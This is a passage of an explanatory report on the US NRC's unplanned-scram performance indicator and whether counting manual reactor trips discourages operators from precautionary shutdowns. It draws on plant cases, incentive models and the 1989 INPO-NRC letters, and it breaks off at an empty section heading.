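# Scram-count performance indicators and the risk of discouraging precautionary manual trips

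## Reactor trips and the indicators that count them

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by driving all the control rods into the core at once. The rods absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. Plants try to limit scrams, and regulators and industry bodies count them. In the United States, a plant with too many in a year gets extra inspection and a worse public rating from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

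Since at least 1989, people in the industry have worried that if every scram counts against a plant, an operator who sees troubling readings on the control panel might hesitate to shut the reactor down by hand. How seriously to take this worry depends partly on which shutdowns count, over what period, and what happens when the count gets too high.

### How a reactor trips

US plants all report their scrams under the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade and policy body, produces this manual jointly with the NRC. It defines a scram broadly, as a shutdown by the rapid addition of negative reactivity, meaning anything that pushes the chain reaction towards dying out. Inserting the control rods is the normal method, but injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, also counts.

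After a scram stops the chain reaction, fission products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat, at first several percent of the reactor's full power. The scram puts the reactor in a much safer state, but the crew and the plant's cooling pumps and valves must then work properly for days to remove that heat.

In an automatic trip, the reactor protection system inserts the control rods without operator action. It does so when enough independent instrument channels show that a quantity such as neutron flux, coolant pressure or water level has passed its preset limit. In a manual trip, the operators insert the rods from the control room. Sometimes a written procedure requires this once a named condition appears. In a precautionary manual trip, no procedure requires a shutdown and no automatic limit has been reached, but the operators judge that shutting down is prudent. The industry calls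 this kind of choice a conservative decision.

Operators can have good reason to trip a reactor before the protection system does. Suppose a pressurised-water reactor loses a pump that feeds water to its steam generators, the vessels that remove heat from the reactor. The water level in them starts to fall, and if the crew does nothing, the protection system will trip the reactor when the level reaches its low limit. An operator who trips it a little earlier gets the same shutdown with more water left in the steam generators to remove decay heat afterwards.

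Some problems have no automatic trip limit. These may include smoke from an electrical cabinet or a series of alarms that does not match any event the crew has trained for. The protection system monitors a fixed set of quantities, whereas operators can respond when they no longer understand what the plant is doing. Engineers set the automatic limits with margin, so a late manual trip will usually end well, but a crew that waits has given up one layer of defence and is relying on the automatic system.

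### A safeguard and a symptom

A trip is the right response to many upsets, but it interests regulators mainly as evidence that an upset occurred. The NRC divides reactor safety into areas called cornerstones, and the scram count belongs to the "initiating events" cornerstone. This covers turbine trips, loss of feedwater, loss of offsite power, and other disturbances that could lead to an accident if enough later defences also failed. When there are fewer such events, those defences are needed less often.

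The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper to the agency's commissioners, gives two reasons for treating scrams as a meaningful measure of performance. Events that disturb a plant's stability can challenge both its safety systems and its operators, and scram data are objective. Scrams also matter commercially, because a tripped reactor sells no electricity until the plant has found and fixed the cause and restarted, and the sudden change in temperature and pressure is hard on equipment.

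A failed feedwater pump is the same failure whether the protection system or an operator trips the reactor, and this is the basic case for counting both automatic and manual trips. The case is weaker when operators trip the reactor as a precaution and the suspected problem turns out not to exist, because the count then includes a disturbance that the crew introduced, though for good reason.

### The NRC's formula

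The NRC adopted its present scram indicator as part of the Reactor Oversight Process, the system for grading plants that it put into force in April 2000. The earlier system had a reputation for inconsistency and subjectivity, and numerical indicators were part of the remedy. Each quarter the company that runs a reactor reports two numbers: the unplanned scrams that occurred while the reactor was critical (that is, while it was sustaining a chain reaction), and the hours for which it was critical. The indicator covers the last four quarters:

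**value = (unplanned scrams, manual and automatic, while critical × 7,000) ÷ critical hours**

Multiplying by 7,000 converts the result to approximate scrams per year, because a reactor that runs for about 80% of a year's 8,760 hours accumulates roughly 7,000 critical hours. The constant only sets the scale, so it matters little whether 80% is still realistic. Dividing by critical hours matters more, because a reactor that was shut down for repairs for half the year had half the opportunity to scram.

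In a worked example in NEI's guideline, a reactor has two scrams over four quarters and 7,456 critical hours, which gives an indicator value of 1.9. In the next three quarters it has one scram, then two, then two more, while older ones drop out of the window. The indicator rises to 2.4, then 4.1, then 5.1, with the last value based on six scrams in 8,183 hours. Each scram counts toward the indicator for a year.

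Rates are unreliable when the denominator is small, so the indicator is reported as "N/A" if the reactor had fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters. One scram in exactly 2,400 hours gives a rate of 2.9, just inside the best grade, which ends at 3.0. A single scram therefore cannot move a plant out of the best grade, but two scrams can if the reactor ran for less than about 4,600 hours.

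### Which scrams count

Under the guideline, a scram is "unplanned" unless it was an intentional part of an operation or test that a normal procedure directed. Trips caused by equipment failure, spurious signals or human error all count, as do trips that the crew carries out because an abnormal or emergency procedure calls for them. A scram during delicate work that carries a high chance of one also counts, because nobody intended it.

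The exclusions take more care to follow:

- Scrams that the crew plans as part of a test do not count, nor do trip signals while the reactor is subcritical.
- A manual scram from 35% power or below does not count if it completes a planned shutdown under normal operating procedures.
- When the plant's licence conditions require a shutdown because some piece of equipment is out of service, a manual scram at the end of it is exempt, provided that the crew followed the normal shutdown procedure. A scram to avoid overrunning the time limit in those same conditions does count.
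- Shutdowns in anticipation of an outside threat, such as a tornado or a range fire near the power lines, are exempt.

The guideline exempts orderly manual trips from the scram count. An operator with hours to spare can lower the power and trip the reactor at 30% without adding to the count, though the reduction may register in a separate indicator for unplanned power changes. Precautionary trips are usually made from full power because a reading looks wrong, so they are not exempt, and the formula gives them the same weight as automatic trips.

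Scram data are objective about whether the rods went in, but the NRC and the industry are still negotiating when a manual scram counts as "unplanned" rather than part of an orderly shutdown. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, an eighth revision of the guideline replaced the 2013 text in January 2025. In slides for a public meeting shortly before that, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-02, Rev. 8* (2024), the industry asked for clearer wording on manual scrams in a normal shutdown sequence. It wanted to distinguish a scram after the crew has disconnected the generator from the grid in order to shut down from one made because a disturbance has brought the plant to its trip criteria. It also raised the case of a scram during turbine testing after major maintenance, when engineers expect some rubbing and vibration. Draft examples went into the new revision but were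 removed after questions from the NRC, and the two sides put the subject off to later meetings.

### Thresholds and where they come from

The NRC grades each indicator green, white, yellow or red. Its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, keeps the scram thresholds at 3.0, 6.0 and 25.0. The third column below converts them into whole scrams for a reactor that was critical for 8,000 hours, a little over 90% of the year.

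| Band | Indicator value | Scrams in 8,000 critical hours | Basis for the lower boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or less | 0 to 3 | none |
| White | above 3.0 | 4 to 6 | about 95% of plants were at or below it |
| Yellow | above 6.0 | 7 to 28 | core damage frequency up by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Red | above 25.0 | 29 or more | core damage frequency up by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

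The green-white threshold has a different basis from the other two. NEI supplied charts of the highest value each plant had recorded, and the NRC picked a round number that left about 95% of plants in the green band. It rejected the more usual method, the mean plus two standard deviations, because a few very poor performers would have raised the threshold and made it too lenient. A white rating therefore means that a plant is an outlier among its peers. The agency describes performance in the white band as still acceptable, with a minimal loss of safety margin.

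The upper two thresholds come from probabilistic risk models, which estimate how often a combination of failures would damage the reactor core. Analysts raised the scram rate in the models and tracked the change in estimated core damage frequency. They used seven of the NRC's simplified models and six models from plant operators, and NEI contributed results from twelve more operator models. The yellow threshold is the scram rate that adds 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, which the NRC already used as the limit for acceptable changes to a plant's licence. The red threshold is the rate that adds ten times as much. As a check, the staff ran the 3.0 threshold through the same sample of models and found a smaller increase than the one that defines yellow.

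The red threshold is so high because each extra scram adds little to the modelled risk, provided that the safety systems work when needed. The only threshold with any practical bearing on a decision in the control room is 3.0, which the NRC based on how other plants were performing at the time, not on an estimate of danger.

The thresholds are the same for every plant, although the NRC accepts that the risk behind a given value may vary considerably with a plant's design. The staff tested the proposed indicators on 17 reactors that senior managers had already rated from superior to "watch list". Together, the indicators separated the best reactors from the worst but did poorly with those in the middle. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures tracked the earlier ratings most closely, and the scram rate tracked them less well.

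NRC staff found that reactors scrammed about half as often from 2020 on as in the first five years of the oversight process, with a slight rise at the end of the period. The 3.0 threshold has not changed, so fewer plants now exceed it than the 5% it was set to identify. Across all indicators, the average number of results worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

### What a white result brings

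The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the agency's current rules for responding to results, places each reactor in one column of a table called the Action Matrix. A reactor with nothing worse than green is normally in Column 1 and gets only the routine baseline inspections. One white indicator moves it to Column 2.

The operating company then has to analyse the causes, and NRC inspectors review that analysis in a supplemental inspection. Agency managers discuss the deficiencies and the proposed fixes with the company, which may take no more than a conference call. The NRC sends an assessment letter, normally within seven weeks of the end of the quarter (nine for the second quarter), and lists the reactor in its new column on a public website. The NRC's *Performance Indicators* page shows the colours for each plant. The company must also supply a short comment explaining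 the breach in language the general public can understand.

A reactor whose indicator goes white stays in Column 2 until a supplemental inspection has ended satisfactorily, even if the indicator improves in the meantime. If the inspectors are not satisfied, they come back. For example, when the indicator goes white in the second quarter and returns to green in the third because an old scram has left the four-quarter window, the NRC opens a substitute white finding to keep the reactor in Column 2. A company that has just had its fourth scram of the year can therefore expect to carry a visible mark for two quarters or more, whatever happens next.

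A yellow result puts a plant in Column 3, which brings a deeper inspection and a meeting that should be public. Until recently, several white results could also put a plant there. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners ended this early in 2026. The change softens the consequences of scrams, because the NRC has a second scram indicator, for trips with complications, and a bad year could turn both white.

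The law firm also describes a change in the same package under which a white finding no longer moves a reactor out of Column 1 if the company discovered the problem itself. The stated purpose is to encourage companies to look for problems, but the change applies only to inspection findings. Oddly, a crew that detects trouble early and trips the reactor by hand gets no similar credit in the scram count.

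These consequences are modest by regulatory standards. They include no automatic fine or shutdown order, and the extra inspection covers one topic. But utilities dislike public marks against them, and a white result takes up managers' time. The gap between Column 1 and Column 2 may also have widened. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for a smaller baseline programme which, with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The scram indicator remained in place after these changes, though the staff had planned to review the individual indicators case by case from January 2026.

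### Counts that leave manual trips out

Some other bodies exclude manual trips from their indicators. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which the world's plant operators review one another, has long used an indicator called unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 hours critical. It has the same scale as the NRC's indicator but counts only trips by the protection system. Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, publishes a reactor trip rate that also excludes manual trips.

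The difference can be large for a single reactor. For a reactor with four unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours, three of them manual, the NRC's formula gives 3.5, which is white. The automatic-only formula gives 0.9, which would draw no special attention. The total count approximates how often something went wrong enough to end in an unplanned shutdown. The automatic-only count approximates how often the plant reached a protection limit before anyone intervened, and it misses upsets that operators ended by hand.

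WANO now supplements its count of automatic scrams with an indicator for total unplanned scrams, both automatic and manual, per 7,000 critical hours. This brings its reporting closer to American practice. The NRC considered replacing its own indicator after some industry representatives objected to the inclusion of manual scrams. It ran a six-month pilot of a replacement and decided in 2002 to keep the original.

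## What counting does to a decision to trip

The worry about scram counts is a claim about incentives, which the model below sets out. The model is this report's own. No regulator or industry body uses it, and it leaves out most of what a crew thinks about during a real upset.

### Tripping now or waiting

Suppose control room readings look wrong, and the crew can either make a precautionary trip now or wait and investigate. Let p be the probability that an automatic trip follows if the crew waits. With probability 1 − p, the problem clears or someone fixes it, and the reactor keeps running.

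If operators wait, an automatic scram follows with probability p. Under a total count, which includes manual trips, tripping now adds one scram and waiting adds p on average, so tripping worsens the expected count by 1 − p relative to waiting. Under an automatic-only count, tripping now adds nothing and waiting still adds p, so tripping improves the expected count by p.

| Chance of an automatic trip if the crew waits | Total count | Automatic-only count |
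|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.1 scrams against tripping | 0.9 scrams in favour |
| p = 0.2 | 0.8 scrams against tripping | 0.2 scrams in favour |

When the probability p that a trip will happen anyway is 0.9, a total scram count hardly affects the crew's decision. When p is 0.2, four in five manual trips add a scram that waiting would have avoided. A total count therefore discourages manual trips most when the need for one is most doubtful.

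A low p can mean that little is wrong, or that the problem, such as smoke, has no automatic limit and so would not cause an automatic trip. The two cases are the same in the model and in the count, although with smoke only the operators can shut the reactor down in time.

The two counts differ by exactly one scram whatever p is, and neither is neutral unless the outcome is certain. A neutral count would have to add p for each manual trip, but nobody can observe p afterwards, because once the crew has tripped the reactor, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise.

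Waiting can also count against a plant under the NRC's system. If the crew responds by cutting power by more than 20% of full power within 72 hours of finding the problem, the change counts toward a separate indicator, which turns white above 6 per 7,000 critical hours. That threshold is twice the one for scrams, so a power cut still counts less against the plant in the indicators than a scram does.

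One event shows how p can be close to 1. On 4 April 2020, at the Callaway plant in Missouri, a valve that regulates feedwater to one of the steam generators malfunctioned at full power. According to the plant's event report, *Reactor Trip and AFW Actuation Following Spurious MFRV Closure* (2020), published by the NRC, an alarm sounded at about 01:13. An operator took manual control of the valve but could not restore the water level. When the level had fallen to about 30%, the supervisor ordered a manual trip, but the level reached the automatic limit of about 17% before the operators could carry out the order. All of this took roughly two minutes. If the operators had tripped the reactor a few seconds earlier, the plant's score under the NRC's formula would have been the same, but a count of automatic scrams alone would have been one lower.

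A count of automatic scrams alone leaves out trips that crews make by hand before the automatic system acts, such as two in 2020. In August, a bypass valve failed open at another pressurised-water reactor and the water level in the steam generators began to rise. The crew tripped the reactor by hand from 92% power when the level in one generator reached 78%, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 18, 2020* (2020). In November, a crew elsewhere tripped from 75% power because it could not isolate a leak in the turbine's high-pressure fluid system, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 02, 2020* (2020).

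### The third scram and the fourth

In the model so far, every scram carries the same penalty, but the NRC's consequences begin only when the indicator exceeds 3.0. Even if a reactor is critical for every hour of the year, four scrams give 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,760 = 3.2, so a fourth scram within four quarters always turns the indicator white. Three scrams give 21,000 divided by the critical hours, which exceeds 3.0 only if the reactor was critical for fewer than 7,000 hours, meaning it was shut down for more than about 73 days of the year.

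This makes the pressure very uneven. Suppose a reactor has unplanned scrams at random, on average one every two years, that it runs for more than 7,000 hours a year, and that no scram already on its record expires in the next six months. The table shows the chance that its indicator turns white within those six months.

| Scrams already on the record | Chance of white without a trip today | Chance of white with a trip today | Difference |
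|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 2.6% | 22% | 19 points |
| 3 | 22% | 100% | 78 points |

The weight against a precautionary trip is the last column multiplied by 1 − p. For a crew with no scrams on record and a doubtful reading (p = 0.2), tripping adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to the risk of a white rating. With three scrams on record, the same decision adds about 62 percentage points. The assumed scram rate is a guess, but at any plausible rate the incentive against tripping is slight at most reactors most of the time and severe at a few.

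The pressure also eases after the fourth scram, because a reactor with 8,000 critical hours doesn't reach yellow until its seventh. A fifth can still lengthen the white period, as happened at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey.

### Salem 2 and Callaway

Salem 2 tripped in August 2015, twice in February 2016 and again in June 2016. The NRC's *Salem Generating Station Unit 2* (2017) reports that the fourth trip turned the unit's indicator white. A fifth trip followed at the end of August. By then the first trip had left the four-quarter window, so the total stayed at four, and the indicator did not return to green until the first quarter of 2017.

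The five trips at Salem 2 were all automatic. They began with a ground fault on a pump motor, a relay whose setting had drifted, water dripping onto another relay, a loose wire inside a new transformer, and brackish cooling water leaking onto an electrical enclosure. The NRC inspectors found that the operators had responded properly each time and that safety systems had worked as expected. Nobody had a decision to trip that the count could have influenced, and counting only automatic trips would have given the same value.

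The count worked as its defenders say it should. PSEG, the operating company, concluded from six root-cause analyses that managers had paid too little attention to equipment reliability. It listed more than 700 single components whose failure could trip the reactor and planned modifications to remove 61 of them. The trips themselves had done little harm, since uncomplicated trips make up only about 10% of the initiating events that raise the estimated core damage frequency in Salem's risk model. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, used Salem 2's chart as his example of a useful indicator. In *Reactor Oversight Process*, Lochbaum (2016) described the white band as a warning that comes before a decline in performance has consequences for risk.

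Callaway shows how a third scram can be enough to move the indicator out of green. After the feedwater trip in April 2020, the reactor tripped again on 27 September because of a main generator fault. It was at 98% power near the end of a fuel cycle, according to the NRC report. The scram indicator was still green for that quarter, the News Tribune reported. The plant shut down for refuelling in October, and Ameren Missouri announced on 22 December that the work was complete (*Successful Refueling Enables Callaway Energy Center to Continue Providing Carbon Free Energy*, 2020). Two days later the generator failed again and the reactor tripped automatically from 90% power, according to the NRC's *Callaway Plant Automatic Reactor Trip Due to Main Generator Fault*.

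The indicator went white for the fourth quarter, which NucNet attributes to the three scrams combined with fewer critical hours than normal. Under the formula, three scrams turn the indicator white only if the reactor was critical for fewer than 7,000 hours, as it was because of the long shutdown. With 8,000 critical hours, the same three scrams would have given 2.6, which is green. Callaway refuels every 18 months, so it can have fewer scrams in some years than in others before the indicator turns white, for reasons unrelated to how often something goes wrong.

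White ratings lasted much longer at both plants than the scrams that caused them. Salem 2 stayed in Column 2 until October 2017, nearly 16 months after its fourth trip, because the company did not report that it was ready for the supplemental inspection until July of that year. Callaway told the NRC in January 2022 that it was ready, and the NRC's *Annual Assessment Letter for Callaway Plant* (2022) scheduled its inspection for that March, almost 15 months after the December 2020 trip. The NRC announced that only three of 94 reactors were in Column 2 in its assessment for 2020, and a year later Callaway was one of two. Being on such a short list may matter more to a utility than the inspection does.

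### Rewarding one task among several

In a 1991 article on "multitask" principal–agent problems, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained what goes wrong when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not. In these problems, an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort it cannot see directly. The article's motivating example was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The scores measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity hardly at all, so a strong reward for scores can draw teachers' effort away from what the tests don't measure.

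In the version that fits here, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The best weight to put on the measured task is

**weight = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker puts more effort into it. The denominator reduces the weight when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

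The numerator is the part that matters for the scram count. If the two tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the right reward for the measured task falls as the value of the unmeasured task rises. That reward can fall to zero, in which case a flat salary is better than any bonus.

A scram count measures how well a nuclear plant prevents upsets, but not how ready its operators are to trip the reactor when in doubt. The incentive problem is in one respect worse than for teachers judged on test scores. A precautionary trip adds directly to the count, whereas an hour a teacher spends encouraging curiosity only takes time from test preparation. The operators' conflict would therefore remain even if they had unlimited time and attention.

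Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy was to assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. A utility could do something similar, because engineers and maintenance staff largely determine how often equipment fails, while operators decide when to trip. It could hold the engineers to a scram target and keep that target out of the operators' appraisals and bonuses.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The scram rate reflects the rate of upsets only as long as crews trip the reactor as readily as before. If they become more reluctant, the indicator improves even though the plant has not.

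Salem is a documented case of managers treating the threshold as a target. The scram indicator for the station's other reactor, Salem 1, had turned white after four trips in 2014 and 2015. When Salem 2's indicator did the same a year later, PSEG reviewed its earlier response. According to the NRC report, the review found that the earlier effort had concentrated on recovering margin to the threshold "versus improving ER [equipment reliability] to prevent future scrams/trips". Staff who dealt with the regulator had dominated the earlier investigations, with too few people from operations, maintenance and engineering. This is good evidence that a white rating can direct managers' attention to the number, but it is far from showing that anyone delayed a trip.

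The NRC knew about the general danger when it chose its indicators, and one of its criteria was that an indicator should encourage appropriate action by the companies. The indicator for emergency drills, which measures how often staff classify an emergency correctly and notify the authorities in time, meets this criterion by design. A company with a poor score can dilute its failures by holding more drills. The NRC considered limiting the number that could count, but set no limit because it decided that extra practice was the goal. The scram indicator lacks this advantage, because the quickest and easiest way to improve it is to put off a manual trip.

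### How much the argument proves

Other influences besides the count affect the decision to trip, and the first is money. Let L be the cost of restarting the plant and of the electricity it fails to sell after a trip, and let k be the value the company places on avoiding one more counted scram. Tripping now incurs both for certain, while waiting incurs them with probability p. Under a total count, the safety gain from tripping early must therefore exceed (1 − p)(L + k) to justify it. The count adds to a commercial penalty that is already largest when the need for a trip is most doubtful.

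Callaway has a capacity of 1,215 megawatts. A trip that keeps it off the grid for two days loses about 58,000 megawatt-hours, worth some $1.7 million at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour. If the pressure from having a trip counted is equivalent to a tenth of that loss, including manual trips in the count raises the existing deterrent by a tenth. A utility that resists the pressure of lost revenue would probably also resist the pressure of the count, and a crew that gives in to the pressure of lost revenue would hesitate under any indicator.

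This is a serious objection, but k and L may not affect operators in the same way. Operators learn to put safety ahead of production, and a manager who asked them to keep a doubtful reactor running for the revenue would clearly be wrong. A scram target, however, has the regulator's authority behind it and looks like a safety goal, so a crew trained to disregard lost revenue might still take it seriously. And for a plant that already has three scrams on its record, k may no longer be small compared with L.

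The model does not apply where a written procedure requires a trip at a named condition, because the crew has no decision to make. Plants can write more such conditions, but they cannot write one for every case. Writing more conditions also shifts the incentive to avoid scrams to whoever drafts the procedures, since a trip condition that operators will meet more often means more counted scrams.

Waiting can also produce a worse scram, and the NRC counts those separately. Its indicator for scrams with complications covers trips after which, for example, the plant loses its main feedwater or its emergency injection starts. The indicator turns white above 1.0, so two such scrams in four quarters are enough. It takes four ordinary scrams to guarantee a white rating, so a complicated scram uses up about twice as much of its indicator's allowance, and it also counts as an ordinary scram.

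Suppose, using invented but not outlandish numbers, that a prompt trip has a 5% chance of complications and a trip after waiting has a 30% chance. If a complication adds the equivalent of two ordinary scrams, tripping now counts as 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.1 scrams. Waiting has an expected count of p × (1 + 0.30 × 2) = 1.6p, where p is the chance that the plant trips anyway. The two indicators together therefore favour tripping when p is above about 0.69. At p = 0.9 they favour it by 0.34 of a scram, but at p = 0.2 they favour waiting by 0.78, compared with 0.80 under the scram count alone. The second indicator corrects the incentive when a trip is likely anyway, but barely changes it in doubtful cases.

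Leaving manual trips out of the count gives crews an incentive to trip manually, whether or not the trip is wise. This incentive grows with p, the probability of an automatic trip if the crew waits. A needless scram at full power disturbs the plant. A crew that sees the automatic limit approaching could also trip a few seconds early to keep the event off the record, with no gain in safety. Lost output limits this incentive. If an early trip has no safety benefit, an automatic-only count makes it worthwhile only when p × k exceeds (1 − p) × L, where k is the penalty for a counted scram and L is the value of the output lost in a trip. If k is a tenth of L, p must be above 0.91, which means an automatic trip would have to be almost certain.

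How much either complaint matters therefore depends on the size of k. If the penalty for a counted scram is small compared with lost output, a total count deters few precautionary trips and an automatic-only count provokes few needless ones. If the penalty is large, both distortions are large. The value of k has to come from outside the model, because it depends on how companies and their managers treat a recorded scram.

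## What industry leaders, regulators and survey respondents said

Long before the NRC adopted its present indicator, people in the industry were arguing about how regulators and managers treated recorded scrams. The most persistent critic was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to evaluate one another's plants and raise their standards.

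### INPO's letter of September 1989

On 8 September 1989 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to James Taylor, the acting head of the NRC staff, about the agency's use of performance indicators. In *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, Taylor (1989) forwarded the letter to the commissioners with INPO's earlier correspondence, dating back to 1984.

Pate argued that if the NRC kept treating the number of scrams as a measure of a plant's quality, plant staff could come to see any scram as a failure. An operator might then hesitate to trip the reactor even when he thought it was warranted, and technicians might adjust or calibrate equipment less conservatively to avoid a scram. Pate had the same worry about forced outages, in which a plant shuts down for repairs.

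Pate had evidence that the pressure existed. NRC regional staff then graded each plant in periodic written reviews called SALP reports. INPO reviewed 61 recent ones and found that 37 mentioned unplanned automatic scrams. In one, from March 1989, NRC staff called for more management attention to reducing reactor trips. In another, from August, they compared 16 trips at a two-reactor station with seven in the previous period and concluded that the company's efforts to reduce them seemed to have failed. Pate also wrote that he kept hearing of regional staff using the indicators to press plant personnel directly.

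He had much less evidence that the pressure had changed what operators did in the control room. He wrote that in a number of events since early 1988, operators had been slow to trip the reactor by hand when conditions called for a rapid shutdown. He named none of the plants, and he conceded that the delays "cannot be directly attributed to NRC pressure on operators". His evidence for a link was that the NRC's reviews had emphasised scram trends at most of those plants. But about 60% of all the reviews INPO had read mentioned scrams, so the same would be expected at most plants in any group, whether or not their operators had been slow.

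Pate also argued by analogy with aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration requires certain equipment to work before a flight leaves, and otherwise leaves the decision to the airline and the captain. He quoted Jerome Lederer, NASA's director of safety during the Apollo programme, who blamed the deaths of many early airmail pilots on the post office department's need to prove to Congress that air mail was reliable. The comparison fits pressure to avoid outages or raise output quite well, because that is pressure to keep the plant running. It fits a scram count less well, because a company can respond by repairing its feedwater pumps, which is what the regulator wants. The analogy holds only if crews respond by delaying manual trips.

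INPO's safety argument against counting manual scrams came with a dispute with the NRC over who should control performance indicators. Pate, speaking for INPO, asked the agency to stop tracking and publishing manual scrams, adopt the ten indicators that INPO and foreign utilities had just agreed on, abandon its work on maintenance indicators, and remove all references to indicators from the SALP reports. INPO had been developing the industry's own indicators since 1980 and regarded them as a tool for utility managers. By Pate's account, it had spent hundreds of hours trying to keep the NRC from duplicating or undercutting them.

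Even so, the worry was probably sincere. In July 1985, more than a year before the commissioners approved a formal indicator programme, Pate told William Dircks, then head of the NRC staff, that no operator should have to worry about tripping a reactor when he believed a trip was needed. He repeated the point in nearly the same words in 1989.

### The NRC's reply

Taylor told the commissioners that his staff generally disagreed with INPO and that INPO's examples did not show widespread misuse. In the agency's reply of 27 October, NRC (1989), he wrote that the NRC knew of no case in which its use of indicators had led a company to take unsafe action. If INPO knew of one, he added, it should tell the company's senior management and the NRC. He did promise to give his staff clearer guidance.

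The two sides were closer on manual scrams than the tone of the letters suggests. The NRC had already left manual scrams out of its own scram indicator because, like INPO, it did not want to make operators hesitate. But it refused to stop collecting and studying data on them.

Its main example was Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983 operators there tripped the reactor by hand during a startup because the water level in a steam generator was low. Investigators found that the automatic system had failed to trip the reactor. They also found that it had failed on 22 February, when the plant reviewed another manual trip so poorly that nobody noticed. That was the first event of its kind at a commercial pressurised-water reactor in the United States. A regulator that ignored manual trips could miss such a failure. But the NRC could investigate every manual trip without counting any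 of them in a score, and that was its policy in 1989.

The reply also raised the opposite danger, that if only automatic scrams were counted, a company could improve its count by substituting manual ones. The NRC had seen one possible instance, which it did not identify. This evidence was about as weak as INPO's evidence for operator hesitation.

Taylor's staff also pointed out that the industry itself celebrated scram reduction. Its journal *The Nuclear Professional* had run a cover article, "Stopping Scrams", about a plant whose scram reduction programme won an award from the American Nuclear Society in 1989. The reply was fair, since INPO had asked every utility in 1985 to set goals for reducing automatic scrams. In 1988 it told utility chief executives that fewer scrams, better thermal performance and less radioactive waste were together saving the industry about $900 million a year.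 An operator uneasy about tripping a reactor in 1989 had reasons from his own company as well as from the regulator, and it would have been very hard to tell which mattered.

### Why INPO counted only automatic trips

Pate wrote in the 1989 letter that INPO left manual trips out because publishing them would add to operators' worry about starting a manual scram. This reason developed gradually over the older letters.

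In July 1984 INPO complained to the NRC about the agency's published figure of 6.5 scrams per plant for 1983. INPO had reported that scrams fell that year from an average of 5.5, but the NRC's figure appeared to show a rise. Pate's letter explained that the NRC had included manual trips, trips during start-up testing and other protection signals in the 1983 figure but not in the earlier average. He objected to the bad comparison, which had embarrassed INPO, and wrote nothing about operators.

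A year later he warned about operators, but his warning covered scram reduction in general and did not separate manual trips from automatic ones. Terence Sullivan, a vice president at INPO, combined the two ideas in August 1988 when he commented on a draft NRC report on scram reduction. He wrote that trying to drive the number of scrams to zero could lead to a dangerous decision, "particularly when manual scrams are included". By then INPO had been using an automatic-only indicator for at least three years. It may have chosen that indicator with the protection of operators in mind, but there is no sign of this in the letters before 1988.

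At its first meeting in May 1989, WANO's governing board adopted a draft set of performance indicators that INPO had developed with UNIPEDE, an international association of electricity companies. The set included the scram rate that counts only automatic scrams.

INPO's position had a difficulty that neither side mentioned. The scrams in most of the NRC reviews that Pate complained about were automatic, and a score based on automatic scrams rewards operators for tripping manually first. Pate's argument that such pressure would make operators slower to trip therefore needed a further assumption, that people who keep hearing that scrams are bad may stop distinguishing between automatic and manual ones, especially with alarms sounding. This is plausible, but if it is true, leaving manual trips out of the formula offers limited protection, and INPO's own campaign against automatic scrams carried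 some of the same risk.

### The consultations of 1999

When the NRC designed the Reactor Oversight Process a decade later, it reversed its policy and counted manual scrams. The staff tried out the system at eight sites for six months in 1999, then surveyed the agency's regional administrators and the regional staff who had taken part. They also published a questionnaire for the public, held meetings near each plant and ran a four-day workshop in January 2000. In February 2000, William Travers, by then the head of the NRC staff, described this consultation to the commissioners in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program*.

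The survey respondents thought the new system was an improvement. Many of their doubts were about the NRC's own work. Regional staff wanted clearer definitions for some indicators and had had little chance to use the new method for grading inspection findings. They disagreed about whether the system would detect a declining plant before it lost much of its safety margin. Questions on the public questionnaire included whether good inspection findings should count in a plant's favour and whether plants needed an overall grade.

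Travers listed seven significant complaints about indicator reporting from people inside and outside the agency. They included ambiguous definitions, thresholds that seemed wrong, a 14-day reporting deadline that was too short, and differences from WANO's definitions. The list did not include the effect on operators of counting manual scrams. That omission is weak evidence that few people were worried, because a summary can leave out a minority's concern and none of the surveys was aimed at control-room operators. But if the fear had been widespread among plant managers, they would probably have raised it during the six-month trial or the four-day workshop that followed.

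### The letter of 13 March and the commissioners' votes

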